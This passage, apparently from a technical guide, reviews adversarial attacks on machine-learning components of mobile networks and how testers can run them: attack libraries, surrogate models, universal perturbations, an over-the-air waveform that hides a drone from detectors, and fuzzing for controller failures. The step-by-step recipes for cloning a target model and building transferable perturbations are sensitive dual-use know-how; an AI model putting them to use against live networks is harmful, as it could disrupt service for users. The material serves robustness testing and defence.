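The survey found that none of the six libraries had attacks designed for nearest-neighbour models, and only ART had one for decision trees. Both kinds of model appear in jamming detection. A decision tree gives the same output throughout a range of inputs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM cannot use it to choose a change. ART's attack instead looks for a nearby leaf with a different label and changes the measurements tested on the path to that leaf. For a single tree, an algorithm can quickly find the smallest change that alters the label, but for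 a large set of trees the exact search takes exponential time. A tester can still use the boundary attack or HopSkipJump, which do not depend on the model's internals.

None of the libraries could use only a model's outputs to produce a universal perturbation, which is a single change that works on most inputs. This is a serious gap for mobile networks, because an outside attacker rarely sees the current input.

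Foolbox lets a tester define a custom failure criterion, such as a user's throughput dropping below a limit. AdverTorch can replace a non-differentiable step, such as the rounding of signal reports, with a smooth approximation while it calculates the gradient. Rounding would otherwise make the gradient zero and block the attack.

The libraries can be a security risk. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* entry describes a flaw in ART's Kubeflow component, in versions up to 1.20.1, that can run an attacker's code when a malicious model file is loaded. Kubeflow is a system for running machine-learning jobs on computer clusters. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists two more critical flaws in the same component. An operator should test a supplier's model on an isolated machine.

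### Eight models and sixteen attacks

In 2022, Zolotukhin and colleagues tested 16 attacks from CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Advbox on eight neural networks that they had rebuilt from published designs. They limited the perturbations to 1%, 10% or 100% of the average signal strength and also tried random perturbations of the same size.

The modulation recogniser was a convolutional network trained on RadioML. The channel estimator used DeepMIMO's model of a room with 64 antennas on the ceiling and inferred the whole channel from 8 of them. One beam selector measured a quarter of the 28 GHz beams, and another used channels at 3.5 GHz to choose a 28 GHz beam. Three recurrent networks each decoded a different error-correcting code, with 50-bit messages for the convolutional and LDPC codes and 16-bit messages for the polar code. The jamming detector was a small network that used the four radio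 measurements described earlier.

The study reports each result as a change relative to the undisturbed model. The table converts these changes to absolute values and shows the most harmful of the 16 attacks at each budget.

| Model and measure | No attack | 1%: worst attack | 10%: random | 10%: worst attack | 100%: random | 100%: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulation recognition, accuracy | 55.2% | 43.4% | 53.6% | 2.1% | 13.6% | 0% |
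| Channel estimation, sum-rate | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% | 88.4% | 15.4% |
| Beam selection from some beams, sum-rate | 98.2% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 15.4% |
| Beam selection from 3.5 GHz, sum-rate | 87.0% | 81.0% | 86.3% | 32.1% | 56.0% | 11.8% |
| Convolutional decoding, bit errors | 4.1% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 14.9% | 32.8% | 62.3% |
| LDPC decoding, bit errors | 7.8% | 8.7% | 8.1% | 16.2% | 26.3% | 64.6% |
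| Polar decoding, bit errors | 10.9% | 11.5% | 11.1% | 16.4% | 35.8% | 72.4% |
| Jamming detection, accuracy | 100% | 55.8% | 92.2% | 40.9% | 53.5% | 0% |

At 1%, random noise made almost no difference to any of the models.

The 10% perturbation budget is the most informative. At that budget, BIM reduced the modulation recogniser's accuracy by 96% relative to its baseline, while random noise of the same size reduced it by 3%. BIM left an accuracy of about 2%, well below the 9% expected from guessing among 11 modulations. Channel estimation was far less sensitive, and the best attack reduced its sum-rate by about 4%.

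The two beam selectors had the same layout, five layers with 2,048 neurons each, and chose beams for the same simulated street. But attacks with the 10% budget reduced one model's sum-rate by 7% from its baseline and the other's by 63%. The difference must come largely from the models' inputs and what they learned, so a tester cannot judge a component's robustness from its architecture alone.

Black-box attacks, which have no access to the model's parameters, were often weaker than white-box attacks at this budget. HopSkipJump removed 65% of the modulation recogniser's accuracy, but the five score-based attacks removed only about 5 to 7%. At the largest budget, the gap between black-box and white-box attacks was smaller, and on some models a black-box attack did the most harm.

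Results at the full budget are less informative about the models, because that budget allows roughly $\delta = -x$, a perturbation that cancels the signal completely. No receiver, learned or conventional, could work under those conditions. The worst attacks on the decoders pushed the error rate above the 50% that guessing every bit would produce. The study did not run conventional decoders on the same perturbed signals, so even its results at the 10% budget cannot show how much of the damage is specific to neural networks.

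All the attacks were also given the exact input and added the perturbation directly to it, so the figures measure the models' sensitivity, not what an attacker could achieve with a transmitter.

### Comparable results from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) attacks models that recognise people and their activities from the way they disturb Wi-Fi signals. It uses Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at signal-to-noise ratios of 40, 20, 10 and 5 dB. If the perturbation counts as the noise, the 40 and 20 dB budgets match the 1% and 10% used in 2022. A simple multilayer network was the most robust on average. The most vulnerable model depended on the task, and results varied widely between settings. As with the two beam selectors, neither the type of model nor its size was enough to predict the outcome, although differences in models and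 budgets rule out a direct ranking across the studies.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a regression task with a more realistic attack route in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*. The attacker transmits during the base station's pilots, so the phone estimates the channel wrongly. The phone then compresses the false estimate with a neural network and sends it back to the base station. Error-correcting codes on the feedback link do not help, because the bits arrive exactly as the phone sent them.

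The attacker trains a perturbation generator using the parameters of both halves of the model and the statistics of its own channel to the phone. During the attack, it does not need the current state of either channel. With 4 dB less transmit energy than the pilots and a strong direct path to the phone, the attack produced a normalised error of 0.84 dB (121% of the channel's energy) in the channel that the base station reconstructed. Random interference with the same energy produced −10.31 dB (9%). The attacked feedback was worse than none, since reporting zero for the whole channel would have given an error of 100%.

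This effect is much larger than the 4% loss for channel estimation in 2022, but the two figures measure different things. The perturbation was also larger, at about 63% of the pilots' transmitted amplitude.

Beam classifiers also remain vulnerable. In *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders*, Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) report 85% accuracy under attack for a classifier with a denoising network in front of it. They object that earlier defences of this type were tested only against fast gradient attacks, which produce coarse perturbations and often fail. High accuracy under attack may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model.

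### Signs of a badly tuned attack

Several results in the 2022 tables look suspicious. A well-tuned PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, because it searches the same set of perturbations more thoroughly. Yet on channel estimation at the full budget, PGD reduced the sum-rate by 21% and FGSM by 84%. At the two smaller budgets, PGD did at least as much damage as FGSM on all eight models, so the implementation seems to have worked, with the problem appearing only at the full budget.

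A step size that is too small would explain this. Suppose PGD takes 10 steps, each 2% of the signal strength. Together they can cover a distance of 20%, which is enough for the 1% and 10% budgets but only a fifth of the 100% budget. FGSM always uses the whole budget in one step. PGD's random start can make this worse, because at the 100% budget it may be far from the original signal, and a few short steps do little to improve what is essentially random noise. The jamming detector's results fit this explanation. At the 100% budget, PGD reduced the detector's accuracy by 51%, not much more than the 46% for random noise, whereas BIM, which has no random start, reduced it by 100%.

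The paper gives no step sizes for PGD, so this is only a plausible cause. A tester who suspects it should record the loss after every step. If the loss is still rising at the end, the attack needs larger steps or more of them. A common rule for $T$ steps is $\alpha = 2.5\,\varepsilon/T$, which lets the steps cover a total distance of 2.5 times the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

Another possible cause is that the attack maximised the wrong quantity. Zolotukhin and colleagues trained the channel estimator to reduce its mean absolute error but measured harm by the data rate after beamforming, and an attack that causes a larger error can do less harm. Suppose the true channel is $H$ and an attack makes the model return $3H$. The error is twice the channel's strength, but the base station normally scales its transmission to a fixed power, so the beam still points the right way and the data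 rate does not change. An estimate with the correct strength but at right angles to $H$ has a smaller error, 1.41 times the channel's strength, but loses the signal completely.

Comparing the losses that the two attacks reached would separate these explanations:

- If PGD reached a lower loss than FGSM, its search was poor.
- If PGD reached a higher loss but did less harm, the loss was a bad guide to the harm.

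In the second case, the tester can rerun the attack with the data rate itself as the objective. Zhai and colleagues found a similar mismatch in CSI feedback, where the ranking of attacks on the phone's estimate and attacks on the base station's reconstruction depended on which error they measured.

An attack called NewtonFool, which tries to lower the probability of the correct class, reduced the jamming detector's accuracy by the same 44.238281% at all three budgets. This figure equals 453/1,024, which suggests that the detector was tested on 1,024 inputs and got 453 wrong. None of the other 15 attacks had any effect at the 1% budget.

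According to the paper, the errors were normal signals labelled as jamming. If the test contained 453 normal signals, the model must have labelled every signal as jamming. GenAttack's scores were identical at the two larger budgets, which makes this more likely. In that case, the 44% reflects the mix of signals in the test more than the strength of the attack. The detector would also have caught all the jamming but raised a false alarm on every normal signal.

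If a model gives the same output for many different perturbed inputs, the perturbation may have exceeded the budget, or there may be a numerical fault. A very confident model has a gradient close to zero, and dividing by it can produce enormous or undefined values. The tester should count the outputs in each class, measure the perturbation that reached the model and check it for undefined values. If the perturbation is valid and within the budget, the tester can feed the model unrelated random inputs to see whether it tends to give the same output for anything unfamiliar.

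Random noise is the simplest baseline for all these attacks. At the full budget, 30 of the 128 combinations of attack and model did less harm than random noise. Some of these results look like failures of the attack, but others are understandable because C&W and similar attacks are designed to find small changes, not to use the whole budget.

| Sign | Example from 2022 | What to check |
|---|---|---|
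| No effect at any budget | ZOO and the Square attack on jamming detection | Whether the library returned the original input after a failed search, and whether the scores reached the attack |
| Less harm than random noise | C&W on channel estimation at full budget: 3% against 11% | The size of the perturbation, and whether the attack stopped at its first success |
| A black-box attack wins | HopSkipJump on beam selection from some beams at full budget: 84% against 59% for PGD | PGD with more steps, several random starts and a different loss |
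| Nearly all gradient attacks have no effect | Eight of the nine white-box attacks on jamming detection at 1% | Whether rounding or an overconfident output makes the gradient zero, or the budget is simply too small |

No algorithm worked best on every model, so Zolotukhin and colleagues recommend running as many as possible and keeping the smallest successful change any of them finds. When the maximum size of the change is fixed, the equivalent is to keep the most harmful result for each input, whether it came from an attack algorithm or from random noise.

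Before spending hours on a real component, a tester can also try each attack on a model whose weakest point is known, such as the two-measurement detector above. With a budget of 0.5 per measurement, the detector's lowest possible margin is −0.23. If the lowest margin a PGD implementation finds is well above this, the implementation has the wrong settings or a bug.

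## Testing without access to the model

The attack algorithms described above all need a model's exact input, but an outsider usually sees neither the input nor the output. Even someone who can read the input may be too slow to use it, because an xApp makes a decision at least once a second and a perturbation computed for one set of measurements may not work on the next.

Attackers without access to a model usually rely on surrogate models and universal perturbations. A surrogate is trained to imitate the target and supplies the gradients that the attacker cannot get from the target itself. A universal perturbation works on most inputs, so the attacker can prepare it beforehand. Many attacks combine the two by computing a universal perturbation on a surrogate. According to *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025), O-RAN's security working group acknowledges that attackers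 with no prior knowledge of a model can succeed by querying it or by transferring examples from another model.

### Training a surrogate

Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) give a typical procedure in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*:

1. Record the target's inputs and the label that it gives each one.
2. Split the records into a training set and a validation set with the same proportion of each label.
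3. Train several different architectures on the training set. Lower the learning rate when the validation loss stops improving, and stop training if that does not help.
4. Keep the model that agrees with the target on the largest share of the validation set.

The attacker then computes perturbations on the surrogate and applies them to the target. This works when the two models make mistakes on the same inputs. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) cites findings that adversarial examples fill large connected regions instead of scattered points, and that the region from which they transfer can span about 25 dimensions. The more dimensions these regions have, the more likely two models' regions are to overlap.

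Recording can take much longer than training. For one xApp, Gajjar and colleagues used 1,455 sets of measurements taken every 0.5 to 1 second, which an attacker could collect in 12 to 24 minutes. An rApp that decides every 15 minutes would take 15 days to produce as many records for one sector, though an attacker could watch many sectors at once.

### One perturbation for many inputs

The fooling rate of a universal perturbation $u$ is the share of inputs whose label changes when $u$ is added:

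$$\Pr_x\big(C(x+u)\neq C(x)\big),$$

where $C$ is the classifier. It differs from the loss of accuracy. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 inputs correctly, and $u$ changes 300 labels, turning 280 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. The fooling rate is 30%, but accuracy falls by only 26 percentage points, from 95% to 69%.

The iterative algorithm builds $u$ from many small corrections:

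1. Collect a sample of inputs and start with $u=0$.
2. Take an input $x_i$ and check whether $u$ already changes its label. If it does, go on to the next input.
3. If it does not, find the smallest extra change $r$ for which $C(x_i+u+r)\neq C(x_i)$, for example with DeepFool.
4. Add $r$ to $u$ and project the sum back into the perturbation budget.
5. After the last input, measure the fooling rate over the whole sample. Repeat from step 2 until it reaches the target or the allotted time runs out.

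If the budget limits the total length of $u$ to $\varepsilon$, the projection is

$$u \leftarrow (u+r)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|u+r\|_2}\right).$$

For example, with $\varepsilon=0.4$, a sum of $(0.3, 0.4)$ has length 0.5, so the projection shrinks it to $(0.24, 0.32)$. If the budget limits each value separately, the projection clips each one to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Either projection can undo the change of label that $r$ has just caused, which is one reason the algorithm needs several passes. A tester should measure the final fooling rate on inputs outside the sample, because $u$ may overfit the sample.

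For a targeted universal perturbation with chosen label $t$, step 2 checks whether the label is already $t$, and step 3 requires $C(x_i+u+r)=t$.

Fooling rates often have a ceiling below 100%. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, the model classified packets from ten LoRa devices by sender, and the attack's success rate levelled off at 90% however strong the perturbation was. A strong perturbation made the model assign every packet to the same device, so packets that did come from that device were still labelled correctly. A detector with two labels, tested on equal numbers of each, has a similar ceiling of 50% if the perturbation pushes every input towards one label.

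### The main direction of many perturbations

Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, also use a method that needs no repeated passes. They compute the gradient $q_i$ of the loss for each of $N$ inputs, which is the direction of a one-step attack on that input, and combine the gradients in a matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i q_i^{\top}, \qquad v^{\top}\hat\Sigma\, v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(v^{\top}q_i\big)^2.$$

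The second formula measures how well a direction $v$ of length 1 aligns with all the gradients. The eigenvector of $\hat\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalue maximises this alignment, and scaling that eigenvector to the budget gives the universal perturbation.

Squaring removes the sign, so the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ both count as perfectly aligned with $v=(1,0)$, although a step along $v$ raises the loss for one input and lowers it for the other. The eigenvector's sign is also arbitrary, so a tester should try both $u$ and $-u$ and keep the more harmful one.

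Lei and colleagues tested this method on two neural decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT, with four error-correcting codes and three noise levels. In all 24 combinations, it did more harm than gradient ascent on the average loss. They also used gradient ascent and PGD to prepare perturbations on ECCT, then applied them to other decoders. The table shows the average number of frames each decoder processed per frame error at the lowest noise level.

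| Decoder | No attack | Random noise | Universal | PGD, separate for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT (neural) | 11,000 | 3,600 | 800 | 17 |
| CrossMPT (neural) | 17,000 | 3,800 | 880 | 55 |
| Min-sum (conventional) | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product (conventional) | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

The perturbations transferred well to the other neural decoder but hardly affected the conventional ones. However, the random-noise column casts doubt on the size of this difference. The paper gives the perturbation budget as a thousandth of the signal's energy, which would raise the noise in this test by only about 0.02 dB. ECCT's error rate changes about 80-fold per decibel here, so it should rise by roughly 10%. The random noise tripled it, but raised the sum-product decoder's error rate by only the few percent expected. The neural decoders may have received larger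 perturbations than the paper states.

### An attack on an interference detector

Gajjar and colleagues assume a malicious xApp that can read and write to the shared database. They call the attack black-box, but this attacker sees and controls far more than an outsider who has only a radio transmitter.

The target was an xApp that detects whether a jammer is interfering with a phone's uplink. One version uses spectrograms, which are images of the signal's strength over time and frequency, and another uses four KPMs. The team recorded 3,000 spectrograms on a 5 MHz 4G link, half of them with a jammer transmitting. The attacker observed the target's labels for all 3,000, so the surrogates were probably trained on some of the same images as the target, which would have made it easier to imitate.

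The table gives the target's accuracy under perturbations computed with FGSM on each of five trained surrogates, either separately for each input or as one universal perturbation. The "base" surrogate has the same architecture as the target and represents the attacker's best case. The budget $\varepsilon$ is the maximum change to each pixel, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Surrogate | Agreement with target | Separate, 0.05 | Universal, 0.05 | Separate, 0.2 | Universal, 0.2 | Separate, 0.5 | Universal, 0.5 |
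|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.9% | 0.548 | 0.948 | 0.058 | 0.729 | 0.017 | 0.358 |
| DenseNet121 | 99.6% | 0.918 | 0.994 | 0.662 | 0.892 | 0.221 | 0.373 |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.8% | 0.965 | 0.993 | 0.636 | 0.927 | 0.382 | 0.598 |
| ResNet50 | 98.8% | 0.790 | 0.993 | 0.503 | 0.933 | 0.258 | 0.764 |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.810 | 0.974 | 0.472 | 0.720 |

With the base surrogate and a budget of 0.05, input-specific perturbations cut accuracy to 0.548, but the universal perturbation cut it only to 0.948. At a budget of 0.5, accuracy fell to 0.017 and 0.358, respectively. A detector that always gave the same answer would score 0.5 on this balanced data, and no universal perturbation with a budget of 0.2 brought the target's accuracy below that.

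Part of the gap arises because the universal perturbations used less of their budget. At a budget of 0.05, the universal perturbation from the base surrogate changed each pixel by 0.015 on average, against 0.048 for the input-specific ones. Gajjar and colleagues therefore also compare universal perturbations at 0.5 with input-specific ones at 0.2, which change the pixels by roughly similar amounts. In this comparison, the universal perturbations did better with DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and the single layer, but the input-specific ones did much more damage with ResNet50 (0.503 against 0.764). The results therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that universal perturbations did better for all the cloned architectures.

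Excluding the base model, accuracy under the universal perturbation at 0.5 ranged from 0.373 to 0.764 depending on the surrogate. ResNet50 agreed with the target on 98.8% of inputs but produced the weakest universal perturbation, weaker than that of a single-layer surrogate that agreed on only 62.3%. Agreement was measured on ordinary inputs, most of which may be far from the decision boundary, but a perturbation transfers only if it also moves inputs across the target's boundary.

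### Timing on the live testbed

Computing one FGSM perturbation took 1.4 seconds with MobileNetV2 and 4 seconds with DenseNet121. At those speeds, 64.5% and 87.5% of the spectrograms, respectively, would have passed through unchanged, which implies that a new one arrived about every half second. PGD, DeepFool and C&W were slower still because they need several gradients per input. A universal perturbation only has to be added to each image, and 350 observed predictions were enough to compute one.

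Timing also reversed the ranking of the attacks. MobileNetV2's input-specific perturbations did more damage than its universal one on stored images at a budget of 0.5, but on the live network they often came too late, and the xApp still recognised some of the interference. The universal perturbation made the xApp miss the jammer more consistently and so reduced throughput more.

This delay may not protect other xApps. FGSM needs only one gradient, and 4 seconds is a long time to compute one for a 128 × 128 image, so an attacker with a faster computer might finish in time. The KPM version of the xApp has three small hidden layers, and a gradient for a surrogate that small should take milliseconds. A tester should measure the attack's computing time for each component instead of assuming that a fast control loop rules out input-specific attacks.

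### An attack on a power-saving rApp

For the power-saving rApp, Gajjar and colleagues used 40 days of load measurements from a city's mobile network, taken every 15 minutes. The rApp has six possible outputs, so they used targeted universal perturbations. These were the results at a budget of 0.5:

| Surrogate | Agreement with target | Chosen output | Any wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 99.8% | 79% | 95% |
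| MobileNet | 99.6% | 69% | 90% |
| ResNet | 99.8% | 59% | 90% |
| DenseNet | 99.4% | 32% | 64% |
| Single layer | 84.5% | 33% | 68% |

DenseNet was the best realistic surrogate against the xApp but the worst here. When the team attacked each input separately with PGD, however, DenseNet had the highest success rate at producing the chosen output. A surrogate that works well for one attack algorithm or component may therefore not suit another.

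Attacking 500 inputs with PGD and DenseNet took just under 30 minutes, or 3.6 seconds each. At that speed, one computer could prepare about 250 inputs in the 15 minutes between decisions. That is enough for a small area, but an attack on thousands of cells would need more computers or a universal perturbation. On the emulated network, the attack caused the cell shutdowns described earlier.

### Adversarial training and distillation

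The team repeated the attacks against two defences. Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs with their correct labels to the training data. For the xApp, they made seven perturbed versions of each of 1,500 spectrograms, with budgets from 0.02 to 0.5, and trained on these 10,500 images and the originals. Defensive distillation trains a second model on the output probabilities of the first, which smooths the decision boundary and makes the gradients less useful to an attacker.

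Distillation gave little protection. The attack had to change the pixels by only about 0.05 more on average than it did against the undefended xApp. This makes sense because the attacker takes gradients from a surrogate trained on the target's labels, and so doesn't need the target's own gradients.

Adversarial training worked better. The attack needed an average change of about 0.35 to succeed, about 0.16 more than without a defence. That is a very large change on a scale from 0 to 1, and a simple check on the stored spectrograms might detect it. But the defenders generated their training examples with DenseNet121, the same surrogate as the attacker. A real operator would not know the attacker's surrogate, so the defence might be weaker in practice. On the rApp, adversarial training was again better overall, but distillation was better at small perturbation budgets.

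### What a failed transfer shows

At a budget of 0.2, the xApp model kept 93% accuracy against the universal perturbation from ResNet50 but only 6% against input-specific perturbations from the base surrogate. A vendor who had run only the ResNet50 test might have called the model robust. A transferred attack may fail because of a poor surrogate or a weak attack algorithm, so failure alone does not show that the model is robust. A successful transfer is much more informative, because it demonstrates a weakness that someone without access to the model could find.

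*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* compares two PGD attacks on the same neural receiver, with perturbations 12 dB weaker than the signal. Both made the receiver lose nearly every block of data on the radio channels they were designed for. On new channels, one still caused 23% of blocks to fail and the other only 0.014%. The attacks differed only in the loss they maximised. The one that transferred was designed to corrupt the receiver's confidence in each bit before error correction. Its perturbations concentrated on the pilot symbols, whose positions stay the same when the channel changes.

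A tester who owns the model should therefore run white-box tests as well, and can learn more by comparing three results:

- **White-box, separate for each input:** how badly the model can fail within the budget.
- **White-box, universal:** how much of that harm remains when the attacker cannot see the input.
- **Universal, from several surrogates:** how much remains when the attacker also lacks the model.

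When the attacker used the base surrogate instead of the model itself, the xApp's accuracy at a budget of 0.5 was 0.017 in the first test, 0.358 in the second and between 0.373 and 0.764 in the third. Attacks were much less effective when the attacker couldn't see the input, but those built with the best surrogate were almost as effective as those built with the model itself.

White-box tests can also give false reassurance. In the neural receiver, an attack on the final decoded bits did no better than random noise until the perturbation was nearly as strong as the signal. The error-correction decoder repeats its calculation ten times, and the gradient shrinks so much as it passes back through these repetitions that almost none of it reaches the input. This is gradient masking, where a model looks robust because the attack cannot find a useful gradient. An attack using a loss computed before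 the decoder avoided the problem and, at some power levels, caused a block error rate 10,000 times higher than random noise did. One warning sign of the masking was that 100 steps of PGD achieved no more than a single step.

An operator who buys a closed xApp may have to rely on surrogates. Cox and Bunzel argue that no set of surrogates can cover every possible transferred attack, and suggest using more than two, with at least one similar to the target and one dissimilar. They measure similarity by centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that compares two networks' internal activations on the same inputs. Their example thresholds are 0.55 or more for a similar model and 0.35 or less for a dissimilar one. The proposal is sensible, but they report no experiments to support it. The vendor would also have to calculate the scores, because an operator without white-box access cannot see the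 target's activations.

Choosing surrogates by architecture is unreliable. In the LoRa tests, adversarial inputs crafted on a convolutional network fooled a near copy with two more layers only 52% of the time, while those crafted on a recurrent network, a very different design, fooled the same target 87% of the time. An operator who can submit stored inputs to the xApp should also attack it directly with HopSkipJump, which needs only the final output.

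### Universal perturbations for radio signals

An outsider with a transmitter needs a perturbation that still works when the channel, timing and devices change. The LoRa study tested some of these changes by adding perturbations to the model's input in software. A perturbation prepared from one day's recordings worked about as well on data from later days, so an attacker would not have to update it often. With different devices, a different surrogate architecture and realistic timing combined, it still made a convolutional network misidentify 81.7% of packets.

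Zhai and colleagues trained their attack on channel feedback with many randomly drawn channels so that it could handle changing channels. Their generator computes an output from fresh random numbers and adds a fixed, trained pattern to it, so the transmitted signal can vary from one attack to the next. They ran all their tests in simulation.

In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) transmitted a universal perturbation over the air to attack five image-recognition models that find drones in spectrograms of the 2.4 GHz band. They aimed to hide one type of drone while the detectors continued to recognise three others.

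The perturbation is a waveform about half a millisecond long, which the attacker's radio repeats continuously at a tenth of the drone signal's power. During training, the team shifted the waveform by a random time at every step, so the attacker does not have to synchronise with the drone. They also optimised the radio samples directly. Many earlier attacks changed the pixels of the spectrogram, and such changes are hard to turn back into a signal that a radio can send.

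Tests of the attack placed the drones 3, 5 and 7 metres from the receiver. Without the attack, the detectors missed between 0.2% and 9.6% of the target drone's signals. With the attack, they missed at least 99% in 11 of 15 cases and 71.5% in the case where it was least effective. They never missed more than 18.3% of the other drones' signals.

The transmitted waveform came from surrogates with the same five architectures as the detectors but different training data. When the team left the target's architecture out of the training, which it did only in software tests, the detectors' average precision for the hidden drone fell from 0.90–0.98 to 0.33–0.64. With full access to the target, it fell to 0.08 or less. The attack's success also depended on the type of drone. In software tests with surrogates of the same architectures, two of the five detectors still had an average precision of at least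 0.90 for another drone, the Mavic Pro.

These drones stood still in an office, and their detectors are not part of a mobile network. The random time shifts would be just as useful for testing a 5G component, and the tester could also vary the phase and the simulated channel during training. The tester could then play the finished waveform through a cable and a channel emulator to check whether it still works without synchronisation.

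## Searching for network conditions that make a controller fail

The attacks described so far alter a model's input and leave the network around it unchanged. But a controller that steers traffic or divides capacity can also fail when its measurements are accurate, so network-state fuzzing searches for conditions across the whole network that cause such failures.

Forcing a single wrong decision reveals little, because a good controller soon corrects itself. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) ran a simulated self-driving car 1,000 times, with 100 decisions in each ten-second run, and forced some of its steering decisions hard left or hard right. Forcing one decision never caused a collision, forcing 10% of them caused collisions in 2.3% of runs, and forcing half caused collisions in 11.5%. Their fuzzer, which changed only the starting situation, found 164 collisions. Similarly, a mobile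 network that sends a phone to the wrong cell may move it to the right one a few measurements later, unless the situation keeps causing the same mistake.

The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) separates ordinary shifts in traffic, channel quality and movement from adversarial ones, in which an attacker manipulates measurements, training data, models or the network's surroundings. A search over network conditions covers the ordinary shifts and any conditions an attacker could create with real phones and transmitters.

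Tang and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis, which changes one or a few conditions at a time and compares the controller's response with the expected one. This takes little computation as a first step, but it can miss failures that need several conditions at once. Trying every combination is impossible for all but the smallest networks, so a fuzzer needs some way to choose which ones to test.

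### How the traffic-steering fuzzer works

Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues describe a network of $N$ phones and $M$ cells at time $t$ as

$$S_t = \{P_t, L_t, A_t, C_t\},$$

where $P_t$ holds the phones' positions, $L_t$ the cells' loads, $A_t$ the assignment of phones to cells, and $C_t$ the channel quality between every phone and every cell. For 40 phones and seven cells, that means 80 coordinates, seven loads, 280 possible links and 280 channel values. The fuzzer does not set all of these directly. Each candidate $z$ specifies where the phones are, how the load is distributed and which cells are active. The simulator works out the channels, and the steering policy assigns the phones.

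The fuzzer then scores the candidate on three objectives and tries to make all of them large:

$$f_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_t-\bar h)^2, \qquad f_2 = \frac{1}{\text{Thr}_{5\%}+\epsilon}, \qquad f_3 = 1-J.$$

Here $h_t$ is the number of handovers at time $t$ and $\bar h$ is its average, so $f_1$ measures how much the number of handovers fluctuates. $\text{Thr}_{5\%}$ is the 5th-percentile throughput, $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $J$ is Jain's fairness index.

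Adding the three scores together would require someone to decide how many megabits per second one handover is worth. The team instead used NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for several objectives, which compares candidates without weighting the objectives. One candidate dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The algorithm works as follows:

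1. Create 40 random candidates and simulate them.
2. Choose parents by tournament. Draw a few candidates at random and take the one that fewer others beat, or the more isolated one if they tie.
3. Blend pairs of parents with probability 0.9. If a value is $a$ in one parent and $b$ in the other, the child gets a random value from the range between them, widened at each end by half of $|a-b|$.
4. With probability 0.5, mutate the child by adding normally distributed noise.
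5. Simulate the 40 children and pool them with their parents.
6. Sort the 80 candidates into fronts. The first front contains the candidates that no other dominates, the next contains those that only the first front dominates, and so on.
7. Fill the next population of 40 from the first front downwards. If a front does not fit completely, keep its most isolated members.

The measure of isolation is the crowding distance. For each objective $m$, the algorithm sorts the front by that objective and looks at the neighbours on either side of candidate $i$:

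$$d_i = \sum_{m=1}^{3}\frac{f_m^{(i+1)}-f_m^{(i-1)}}{f_m^{\max}-f_m^{\min}}.$$

A candidate with the lowest or highest value for any objective gets an infinite distance, so the algorithm always favors the extremes. This keeps the 40 candidates from all converging on the same bad situation.

### One generation with four candidates

Suppose the population has only two candidates, A and B, and produces two children, C and D. A certain phone stands 100 metres east of the central site in A and 140 metres east in B. Blending can place the phone anywhere from 80 to 160 metres east in the children, and mutation can move it further. The simulator then returns these results:

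| Candidate | Handover variance ($f_1$) | 5th-percentile throughput | $f_2$ | Jain's index | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (parent) | 4.0 | 12.5 Mb/s | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B (parent) | 1.0 | 20 Mb/s | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C (child) | 2.0 | 5 Mb/s | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| D (child) | 1.5 | 2 Mb/s | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

B scores lowest on everything, so the other three dominate it. A has the least steady handovers, D has the worst throughput and fairness, and C has worse throughput and fairness than A and less steady handovers than D. None of these three dominates another, so they form the first front.

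Only two candidates can survive. A and D are at the ends of the order, so they get infinite crowding distances. C lies between them on all three objectives, and each objective adds 1, so C's distance is 3. The next population therefore consists of A and D.

C broke the thresholds of 10 Mb/s for throughput and 0.7 for fairness, while A broke neither. The algorithm discarded C, a real failure, and kept A, which may not be a failure, because A could lead to failures of a different kind. The final population will not contain every failure, so the harness has to save each one as it occurs.

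### Details that can mislead the search

The instability objective measures the variance in handovers per time step, but the oracle counts a failure when phones average more than three handovers a minute. A network with ten handovers in every time step has a variance of zero, while one with 0, 4, 0 and 4 has a variance of 4. The search would keep the first network only for its scores on other objectives, even though it has five times as many handovers. Adding the average handover rate as an objective would fix this.

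The throughput objective becomes very large when throughput is close to zero. A candidate with a 5th-percentile throughput of 0.01 Mb/s scores about 100, whereas the four candidates above score between 0.05 and 0.50. If such a candidate joins their front, the range becomes so wide that the differences between the other candidates barely affect the crowding distance. Using the negative of throughput instead would rank the candidates in the same order without widening the range so much.

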